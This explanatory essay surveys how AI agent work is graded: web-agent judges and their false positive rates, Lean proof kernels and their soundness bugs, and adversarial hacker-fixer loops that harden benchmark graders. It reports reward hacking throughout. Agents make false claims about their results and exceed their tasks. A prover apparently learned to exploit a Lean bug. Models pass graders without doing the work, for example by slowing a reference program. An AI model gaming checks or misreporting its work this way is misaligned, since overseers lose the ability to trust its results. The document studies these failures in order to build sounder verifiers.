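*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a grader in which GPT-4V receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with people on 75.3% of 300 runs (kappa 0.51) when given only the last screenshot, and on 85.3% (kappa 0.70) when given all of them. The human annotators also had a kappa of 0.70 with one another before discussion. GPT-4V is no longer available, so *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) runs the same procedure with GPT-4o on the last 15 screenshots.

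In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in this design. Agents' final answers often contain false claims that the grader accepts, and a long run contains more screenshots than the model can handle well. In their grader, WebJudge, a model first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones. Finally, it judges the run from the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, without the agent's final answer. With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs by six agents, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's grader with the same model.

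### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a more elaborate grader from Microsoft. One of the paper's example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to either of two magazines and buy it on Amazon.

A model first writes a rubric from the task alone. Here the criteria are to identify the product, find it on Amazon and take the purchase as far as the agent has permission to go. In early versions, the same model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and it tended to choose criteria the agent had already met. Early rubrics also contained requirements the user had never stated. One rubric, for a task about finding a concert and songs by its performers, gave points for ticket prices and web links. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of the verifier's gain in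 agreement with people to better rubrics.

The criteria must not penalise the same mistake twice. One agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report that member's net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier deducted points for choosing the wrong man but not for looking up his net worth. Some criteria are conditional. If a user wants ordinary blueberries only when organic ones are unavailable, the criterion for ordinary ones counts only in that case.

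Next, a model rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and selects the best few for each. Another step records what those screenshots show. The verifier scores the rubric first from the agent's text and actions, then again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In one run, this caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement after opening a page that gave 2.8%.

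The verifier gives a process score and an outcome. The process score, which is the rubric score, measures how well the agent worked. The outcome is a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall can get full marks for process but fails on outcome. Rounding $5.95 to $6 does not matter, but a false claim usually does.

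Before giving the final outcome verdict, the grader makes a separate check for side effects that the rubric does not cover. For example, an agent asked only to compare delivery options for a car part put the part in the shopping basket. Unrequested actions like this almost always fail the run on outcome but only lower its process score. Grading a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls in total.

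### The fall from 85% agreement

Rosset and colleagues compared the three graders on CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labelled runs. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled another 106. WebVoyager's grader accepted 45% of the failed runs in Microsoft's internal set and 60% of those in the Browserbase set. WebJudge accepted 22% and 40% of them, respectively.

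He et al. gave no false positive rate for comparison, but their figures allow an estimate. GPT-4V accepted 58.3% of the 300 runs and disagreed with people on 14.7%. If people accepted 59.1% of these runs, as they did on the whole benchmark, then GPT-4V wrongly accepted about 7% of all runs, or 17% of the failed ones. This weakness was easy to overlook because they reported only agreement and kappa.

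| | Original validation | Microsoft's internal set | Browserbase set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | WebVoyager, based on GPT-4V | Fara-7B | Fara-7B |
| Tasks | WebVoyager, 15 websites | WebTailBench | Online-Mind2Web, 136 websites |
| Model in the grader | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Success rate according to people | 59% | 58% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 45% | 60% |

The false positive rate in the first column and the success rates in the last two are calculated from published figures.

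The later agent, Microsoft's small Fara-7B model, may not have been stronger than the 2024 agent. The Universal Verifier accepted only 37.9% of Fara-7B's runs on the WebVoyager tasks, but this rate is not comparable to the 2024 agent's 59.1%, which was based on a less strict verdict.

The tasks became harder. Xue and colleagues built an agent that only searches Google and opens one result. It solved 51% of sampled WebVoyager tasks but 22% of sampled tasks from their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. On Online-Mind2Web, WebVoyager's grader with GPT-4o agreed with people on only 71% to 77% of runs, depending on the agent, with the highest agreement for Operator, the strongest agent. Much of the fall in agreement from 85% had therefore happened by 2025, for both weaker and stronger agents.

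Runs also became longer. The original agent could take at most 15 steps, whereas Operator's runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. Xue and colleagues found that WebVoyager's grader agreed with people less often on Operator's longer runs. They attribute this to the number of screenshots, but Operator's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones. A grader that accepts too readily makes most of its mistakes on failed runs, so its agreement with people would fall on longer runs even if length didn't make grading harder.

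The definition of success may matter most. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that experts had labelled as successes in another benchmark, and judged 8 of them to be failures under Microsoft's guidelines. If the same share of the successes in the 2024 validation became failures, and GPT-4V had accepted those as often as the other successes, GPT-4V's false positive rate would rise from 17% to about 36% with no change in the agent, the tasks or the grader. Thirty runs are too few for a precise estimate, but a stricter standard could explain a large part of the increase.

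Another problem is that the Universal Verifier influenced the Browserbase labels. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. The reported error rates use the later labels. Of 34 changed outcome judgements, 31 went from success to failure, and each such change can make an older grader's acceptance count as a false positive instead of a correct one. Some changes corrected real oversights. For example, in a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, one annotator had missed a cheaper car in the agent's filtered results.

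### Stronger agents on the same tasks

Xue and colleagues' data permit a cleaner comparison, because all six agents attempted the same benchmark and the same team labelled their runs. The paper gives each agent's success rate according to people and according to WebJudge, and how often the two agreed. The share of all runs that WebJudge wrongly accepted follows from these:

wrongly accepted = (disagreement + WebJudge's success rate − people's success rate) / 2

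Dividing this by the share of failed runs gives the false positive rates in the table.

| Agent | Success rate according to people | False positive rate with GPT-4o | False positive rate with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 14% | 9% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 14% | 6% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 21% | 5% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 16% | 10% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 28% | 10% |
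| Operator | 61.3% | 37% | 17% |

When WebJudge used GPT-4o, it accepted about twice as large a share of failed attempts from the two strongest agents as from the others. With o4-mini, the increase is clear only for Operator. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern for judges of written solutions, but their comparison largely controlled for differences in the tasks. Here, the stronger agents failed on fewer, presumably harder tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the increase.

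The table also shows how much the reference labels matter. WebJudge with o4-mini accepted 40% of the Fara-7B runs that Browserbase's annotators marked as failures on the same benchmark, more than twice its rate for Operator. Fara-7B succeeded less often than any agent in the table, so greater strength can't explain the higher rate. The remaining possible explanations are the labels, changes to the websites and the particular ways Fara-7B fails.

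### Precision on AgentRewardBench

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL. Of the 12 language-model judges tested, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page had the highest precision, at 69.8%.

Many grading errors came from trusting the agent's account of what it had done. One agent was asked to open the item in the second row and second column. It opened the second item in the first row and wrote that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

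Precision depends heavily on how often agents succeed, so it is a poor way to compare judges across benchmarks. The experts accepted 27% of all runs. At that rate, GPT-4o's precision and its recall of 83.1% imply a false positive rate of about 14%. On the Browserbase runs, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 8%, but its precision was only about 64% because Fara-7B rarely succeeded.

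A later model judge exceeded the 70% figure. Xue and colleagues report that WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% precision on AgentRewardBench, though it rejected many successful runs.

### How well the Universal Verifier has been tested

The Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failed runs in Microsoft's internal set and 8% in the Browserbase set. Its kappa with the human outcome labels was 0.64 on the internal set and 0.58 on the Browserbase set. Two Browserbase annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another.

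That conclusion depends on labels that annotators gave after seeing the verifier's reasons. Against their earlier, independent labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, though its false positive rate was still only 5%. The 1% figure is probably optimistic because the developers used the internal set to improve the verifier over 32 experiments. The published rates imply that this set contained 59 failed runs. Even if the verifier correctly rejected 59 new failed runs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%.

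Rosset and colleagues also asked whether the older graders only needed a newer model. The table gives false positive rates on the internal set, with kappa in brackets.

| Model in the grader | WebVoyager's grader | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% (0.31) | not reported | 36% (0.53) |
| o4-mini | not reported | 22% (0.44) | 15% (0.59) |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% (0.43) | 7% (0.33) | 1% (0.64) |

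By kappa, GPT-5.2 helped the older graders modestly at best, and it made WebJudge worse. It cut their false positives sharply, but WebVoyager's grader then missed 44% of successes instead of 24%, and WebJudge missed 57% instead of 33%. Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design. The kappas support this, since the Universal Verifier has the highest kappa in every row. But its low false positive rate also depends on the newer model, because the same design with GPT-4o accepted 36% of failures.

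All the human-labelled runs in CUAVerifierBench come from Fara-7B. Rosset and colleagues also ran GPT-5 as an agent, but used the Universal Verifier's verdicts as the reference instead of human labels. By that standard, WebJudge accepted 23% of Fara-7B's failures on Online-Mind2Web and 49% of GPT-5's. WebVoyager's grader accepted 60% of Fara-7B's failures on its own benchmark and 72% of GPT-5's.

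Errors in the reference could cause most of the increase on Online-Mind2Web, so these increases are weaker evidence than they seem that graders do worse on stronger agents. In the Browserbase set, the Universal Verifier missed 31% of successes. If its error rates were the same for GPT-5, about 40% of the GPT-5 runs it rejected would really be successes, compared with 5% for Fara-7B. Even if WebJudge accepted 80% of real successes and 20% of real failures from both agents, its apparent false positive rate would rise from 23% for Fara-7B to 44% for GPT-5.

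The missed successes would also distort scores. With the Browserbase error rates, an agent that succeeds 17% of the time would score 18%, while one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 57%. But the error rates vary. The Universal Verifier accepted 71% of GPT-5's runs on the WebVoyager tasks, which would be impossible if it missed 31% of successes there. Human labels on GPT-5's runs would show how accurate the verifier remains on a stronger agent.

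### Programmatic graders and longer tasks

Programmatic graders tend to reject successful attempts, the opposite error from the early model judges. On AgentRewardBench, they had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. When a task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, one grader rejected a full sentence naming Acadia National Park because the grader accepted only the name alone.

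On the WebArena benchmark, these false negatives lowered strong agents' scores more. The experts judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of tasks and Llama 3.3 on 22.4%. The official graders gave them 30.8% and 18.4%, which shrank the gap between them from 33 points to 12.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In two-thirds of those cases the grader had rejected a valid result, and in the rest the task was broken. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 17.5% of the verdicts were wrong. One OSWorld task called for the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it provides no evidence about false positives.

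Desktop tasks have since become much longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a corrected version of OSWorld, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, and the same model completes 20.6% of them. The benchmark's graders check the final state at an average of 27 points per task. Code performs most of the checks, and language models decide 11.53% of the total score.

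More checks create more opportunities for error. If full completion required an agent to pass 27 independent checks, and each wrongly rejected correct work 1% of the time, about 24% of perfect runs would count as failures. Partial credit avoids this, because one wrong verdict lowers the score by only about 4% if the checks have equal weight. But a fatal mistake, such as entering the wrong amount on an expense claim, may also lower the score by only 4%.

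To find grading errors, *OSWorld 2.0* had two people complete every task and examined runs by several leading agents for solutions that the graders had wrongly rejected or accepted. One of its examples is a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route.

Some problems may remain. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) criticises two of the benchmark's tasks. One requires a checklist compiled from ten files, which the grader compares with a reference file and gives either full marks or none. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker ones scored 1. Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion, but they do not show that the leading model's checklist was correct. In the other task, they say, a small difference in format or timing can reduce the score for a successfully scheduled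 meeting to zero. They work for Scale AI, which sells training data, and the paper promotes Scale AI's own way of building graders, so the company has a commercial interest in finding faults in other graders.

The review reports that Scale used coding models to write 603 programmatic graders for office tasks, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. Shi and colleagues then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the graders failed the altered document; 25 still gave full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. The reference answers had tested only whether the graders accept correct work, as the developers' fixes did in SWE-bench.

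Model judges can also fail to see parts of such documents. One judge gave a known-correct financial memo only half marks because its software extracted the text and tables but not the charts. It still gave credit for the chart items, even though it reported that it could not verify them. After Shi and colleagues added a model that reads images, the correct memo scored 0.98, and the judge caught an error in another memo, whose chart showed a loss as a gain.

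## Proof checkers for formal mathematics

The office graders missed altered figures because their checks covered only part of what makes a document correct. Such gaps are less likely with mathematical proofs, because the rules of logic determine which steps are valid, and programs called proof assistants can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean in 2013 to show that software was free of bugs. He told Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that even in 2023 nobody imagined how useful it would be for AI. Lean is therefore a good test of whether a verifier can still work on models its designers didn't anticipate.

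### How the kernel checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 3 is an expression of the type "whole number". Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that if h proves "p and q", then "q and p" follows. The second line is the proof. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, works out the type of each part. The right half of h proves q and the left half proves p, so the pair proves "q and p". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof gave the halves in their original order, the kernel would find p where the statement requires q and reject the proof.

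Long proofs consist of many such steps. People and AI systems usually build them with tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or assemble parts of one. Even a complicated tactic full of bugs doesn't make the result less trustworthy, because the kernel checks whatever expression the tactic produces.

A kernel is sound if its axioms are true and its rules derive only true statements from true ones. Every statement a sound kernel accepts is true, by induction on the number of proof steps, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

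A sound kernel therefore accepts no invalid proofs, including kinds that nobody has thought of. A stronger model may make a different mix of errors, but the kernel still rejects all of them, so training against it cannot reinforce an invalid proof.

The kernel's strictness causes false negatives, because it rejects a proof with even a small gap that any mathematician could fill. Failure to find a proof also doesn't show that the statement is false.

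### A proof that nobody has read

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

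A day later, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, which contained no program code that could interfere with the check. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

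An unsound kernel might also have accepted the proof, so acceptance is not evidence that the kernel is sound. Confidence in this result comes from the argument that the kernel is sound and from the agreement of checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. It also depends on whether the formal statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib before the proof existed. The reviewers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, so neither he nor Claude could have chosen an easier one.

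### Statements that mean something else

The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. Someone could formalise it, wrongly, like this:

```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  fun n => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

In words, for every n there is a p such that, if p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The last line proves this by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than n, so the condition never applies and nothing about primes needs proving. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the formal statement is true, but that statement isn't the twin prime conjecture. The correct version replaces the arrow, "if … then", with "and".

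A mistranslation can also make a true theorem unprovable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which the variables range over Lean's natural numbers. These include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but no proof of it can pass.

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such errors in 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. Their automatic checks found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. They warn that this is not an error rate, because the versions overlap. FormalMath, the largest benchmark, had 141 certified defects among 5,560 problems. ProofNet had 5 among 371, and a manually corrected version had 1. These counts leave out most errors of meaning, which a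 program can't certify. For example, the twin prime statement above has no counterexample and no contradictory assumptions.

Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human readers here. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 92 problems for six kinds of error. It found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It is therefore useful for choosing what an expert should read first.

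The errors can lower or raise benchmark scores. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements, one prover went from solving none of them to three, and another from none to two. Repairing ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the scores of the provers they tested.

Weak statements are especially misleading when provers attempt open problems. An AI system called Aristotle solved the formal version of number 124 in a list of problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but this version was easier than the question Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

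With a fixed set of statements, a success from a stronger prover is more trustworthy. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formalised open problems are trivial by mistake and that every prover solves those 20. A prover that also solves 1% of the others has about 30 successes, and two-thirds of them are spurious. A prover that also solves half of the others has 510 successes, and only 4% of them are spurious.

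This changes if the prover also writes the statements. Even with a sound kernel, training that rewards any accepted proof would favour statements that are weaker than intended, since they are easier to prove.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by one of its models and cautioned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Xena reports that about 45% came with some Lean code. Three manuscripts, all without Lean code, were retracted within weeks because of a sign error. This is only weak evidence that formalisation helped, because three manuscripts chosen at random would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time.

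A manuscript can come with Lean code even though the kernel hasn't checked its main claim. Among 290 theorems with code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, a substantial but lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, so assuming that it did would be the reader's mistake.

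For many of the manuscripts, nobody had systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones by mid-November. According to Xena, there is no reason to expect the comparisons to fail, but they can take a lot of work. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, and Xena reports no known claim that anyone has checked them carefully.

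According to Xena, the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is the existence of its proof. If the definitions had left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But if a faulty definition let in too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and could still have a proof.

Even experts who understand the formal statement can disagree about whether it answers the original question, and no kernel can settle that disagreement. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had fully formulated its results in Lean. According to Superinteressante, community members confirmed the proof with checkers they had built, while mathematicians still debated whether it solved the problem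 as originally posed.

### Flaws in the checking software

A kernel's soundness protects a result only if the kernel has checked the whole proof. Lean lets users leave a placeholder in an unfinished proof and normally warns them about it, but in versions before 4.20, a bug in a search command could suppress the warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from 2025, depended on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) credits the model's developers with documenting the bug. It also describes another attempt, by the 7-billion-parameter version, that compiled and passed a scan for the placeholder's name. The gap was found with a command that lists the axioms a proof depends on.

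*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model learned to use the bug during reinforcement learning, and that this may be why it beat the 671-billion-parameter version on some problems. If so, the weaker model exploited the checker more than the stronger one did. This explanation is plausible but untested. Retraining both models with a corrected version of Lean would show whether the small model keeps its advantage.

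In 2026 people found flaws in the kernel itself, often with help from AI. Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found one in July (Lean, 2026). An attacker could use it to get a false theorem accepted, but only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel. The flaw did not affect Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted proofs.

A second flaw, found the same month, was more serious, and Lean's developers acknowledge that it could defeat comparator too. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, by exploiting a different bug in each. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour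 after receiving a short version of the proof.

Independent kernels protect well against accidents, because two programmers seldom make the same mistake. They protect less well against a policy that searches for an invalid proof they all accept. Kumar's proof relied on two bugs that worked together. Copying code also makes kernels less independent. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because it had reproduced that part of the design.

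Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

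The proof covers con-leche's checking algorithm, but a faulty compiler could still produce a faulty program from it. The developers therefore translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed. A single command rechecks a proof with the official kernel and all four alternatives.

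Flaws outside Lean's kernel can still mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of one such flaw, in code that handles text. The security company found the flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

It is unclear whether AI systems will exploit such flaws without being asked. Breitner (2026), who led the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone told it to. However, he would not notice an exploit that got past every checker. The DeepSeek proofs don't necessarily contradict his observation, since a model can learn that a command earns rewards without setting out to find a bug.

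Stronger models have clearly made it easier to find flaws in Lean. These flaws have less lasting consequences than flaws in a reward model or a language-model judge, because developers can fix a bug and then recheck every earlier proof. Rechecking identifies the proofs that relied on the bug, without an expert having to label anything.

### Rice's theorem and supplied proofs

The proof of Rice's theorem, which *The Verification Horizon* cites against fixed verifiers, shows why the theorem doesn't count against proof checkers.

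No program can decide, for every program, whether it returns 0 on all inputs. If a program D could, we could use it to decide whether any program P stops on any input x, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We would write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then returns 0. Q returns 0 on all inputs exactly when P stops on x, so running D on Q would show whether P stops on x.

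A proof checker receives a claim together with a proof and checks only the proof, so it never has to do D's job. If P stops on x after 1,000 steps, a record of those steps is a proof that the checker can replay. If P never stops, that may be provable too, but for some such programs no proof exists in the checker's system. The checker then accepts nothing, so undecidability causes no false acceptances. The checker accepts a larger share of true claims from a stronger policy, because that policy finds proofs for more of them.

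Stronger provers create a practical problem because their proofs can be very large. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician behind Xena ran out of memory trying to compile it and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports that con-leche checks Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. People in the Lean community have proposed a library of a billion lines, which would take about 11 hours to check at that speed. De Moura warns that the present method for external kernels does not scale that far and that they will need to check changes incrementally. If checking falls behind, people may accept results before a second kernel has checked them, but the kernels will be no less sound.

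### Ordinary software

Lean can also prove that a program meets a specification. De Moura told Superinteressante that such a proof used to cost ten times as much as writing the program, so it made sense only in critical areas such as cryptography. AI may lower the cost. But Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first write a formal specification of how the program should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

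A data-compression program called lean-zip shows what such a specification covers. Ten AI agents wrote the program and proved it correct. One of its main theorems, which Lean's developers present in their slides, says in simplified form:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem guarantees that users get their files back. But it would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so it alone doesn't guarantee that files get smaller. It also doesn't cover damaged or hostile files, because those may not come from the compressor.

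kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in lean-zip that found two, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and no specification ruled this out. The other was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that supports running Lean programs. The search found no errors in the code that the proofs covered, which is strong support for verification and a good illustration of its limits.

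A specification can also describe something other than the program people run. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve to produce cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. They proved the protocol's security in Lean, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code agree. The repository includes a slow verifier with a Lean proof and a fast one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but testing could miss a difference that appears only on unusual inputs.

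A proof checker's guarantees are most useful for components with a short and stable specification, such as compression or a cryptographic protocol. A typical software repair has no such specification. To use a proof checker on SWE-bench, someone would have to turn each issue into a formal statement of the correct behaviour, including everything the developers took for granted. If the repair agent wrote that statement, it could make its task easier by leaving requirements out.

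## Searching for a verifier's flaws before a stronger policy finds them

Lean's developers can recheck old proofs after fixing a bug, but with most other verifiers, a policy may already have trained on a flaw by the time someone notices it. Developers can instead use their current models to search for flaws in advance. This helps only if those models can find the flaws a stronger policy would exploit.

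Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, first measured how common such flaws are. They told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them and without seeing the graders' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). In one case, an agent wrote a required setting into a file as a comment, which has no effect, and the grader gave full marks because the text was there. An overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, later counted 409 such tasks out of 1,860 (22%) from the same number of recorded exploits, so the exact share is uncertain.

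### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues then built a loop of three language-model agents to repair such graders:

1. The solver attempts the task honestly, up to four times. If it never succeeds, the researchers drop the task.
2. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the grader without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop declares the grader robust and stops.
3. The fixer studies the successful exploit and edits the grader to block it.
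4. The solver attempts the task again. If it passes, the edit stays. If not, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.
5. The hacker attacks the new grader, for up to ten rounds.

The hacker can read the grader's code. This access is meant to compensate for the hacker being weaker than future attackers. On one task, the hacker noticed that the grader compared its program's speed with a reference program's, so it slowed the reference down. The grader reported a speed-up of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code never found this trick in 49 attempts. Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs, which helps when many tasks use the same grading code.

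### Results on KernelBench

KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Gemini 3 Flash acted as hacker and fixer on 100 of its tasks for about a day. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with the benchmark's own reference solution. They evaluated the result on one task because all 100 use the same grading code.

The attackers were two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and neither saw the grader's code. In one test they received descriptions of 15 exploits from public reports, and in the other they had to devise their own. Each cell gives Gemini's figure first, then Opus's.

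| Grader | Known exploits that succeeded | Own attacks that succeeded | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% / 44% | 76% / 61% | 98% / 90% |
| Hardened, as the loop left it | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Hardened, then loosened | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 98% / 92% |
| Hardened without code access or sharing | 52% / 44% | 20% / 61% | 98% / 90% |

The defences built with Gemini 3 Flash stopped a stronger model from the same family and one from another company. But the loop's final grader also rejected every honest attempt, because its defences had disabled a standard way of loading custom code. The check for valid work didn't reveal the problem because the reference solution never loads code that way. Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer one honest program that had failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. After that edit, the grader accepted honest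 work at the normal rate and let no attack through.

The same loosening weakened an earlier version much more. After round 5, the strict grader blocked all of Gemini's own attacks, but 61% of them got past the loosened one. The strict grader had also rejected every honest attempt, so blocking the attacks did not show that it could tell them from valid work. An attack success rate therefore means little without the acceptance rate for valid work.

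The last row of the table shows that a search can be misleading when it stops finding flaws. Without the code or shared repairs, the hacker stopped finding exploits after two rounds, and the loop classified the grader as robust. Yet Opus exploited this grader as often as it had the original one.

The zeros in the table are also limited evidence. Each model made only 49 attacks of its own, so by the rule of three the true success rate could be as high as about 6%. An attack counted only if the grader reported a speed-up of at least 12 times, but a policy in training could learn from a much smaller false gain. The attackers also wrote their programs once, without feedback, and the researchers scored the same programs against each version of the grader. A policy in training could adapt because it sees a reward after every attempt.

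### Repairs that reject valid work

The loop did less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, whose graders vary more. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% before hardening to 17% afterwards, and that of known exploits fell from 50% to 39%. This time a language model acted as solver throughout, but the share of honest attempts accepted still fell from 76% to 65%.

On a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This blocks programs that only appear to have found the answer, but it also rejects solutions that change the formula in a defensible way. Some of the other rejections may be correct, since an honest attempt can still be wrong.

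Repairs can also create new openings. When Zhong and colleagues hid the grader's code from the hacker but kept the shared repairs, the success rate of known exploits, after a judge had excluded legitimate solutions, rose from 43% to 51%. They suggest that the repairs added machinery that the exploits could use. Another task could not be repaired because it required the agent to erase a file securely, which looks the same as normal deletion from inside the test environment.

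Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their hardening runs and tests cost about $5,000 in model fees. The main KernelBench experiments also took about 48 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

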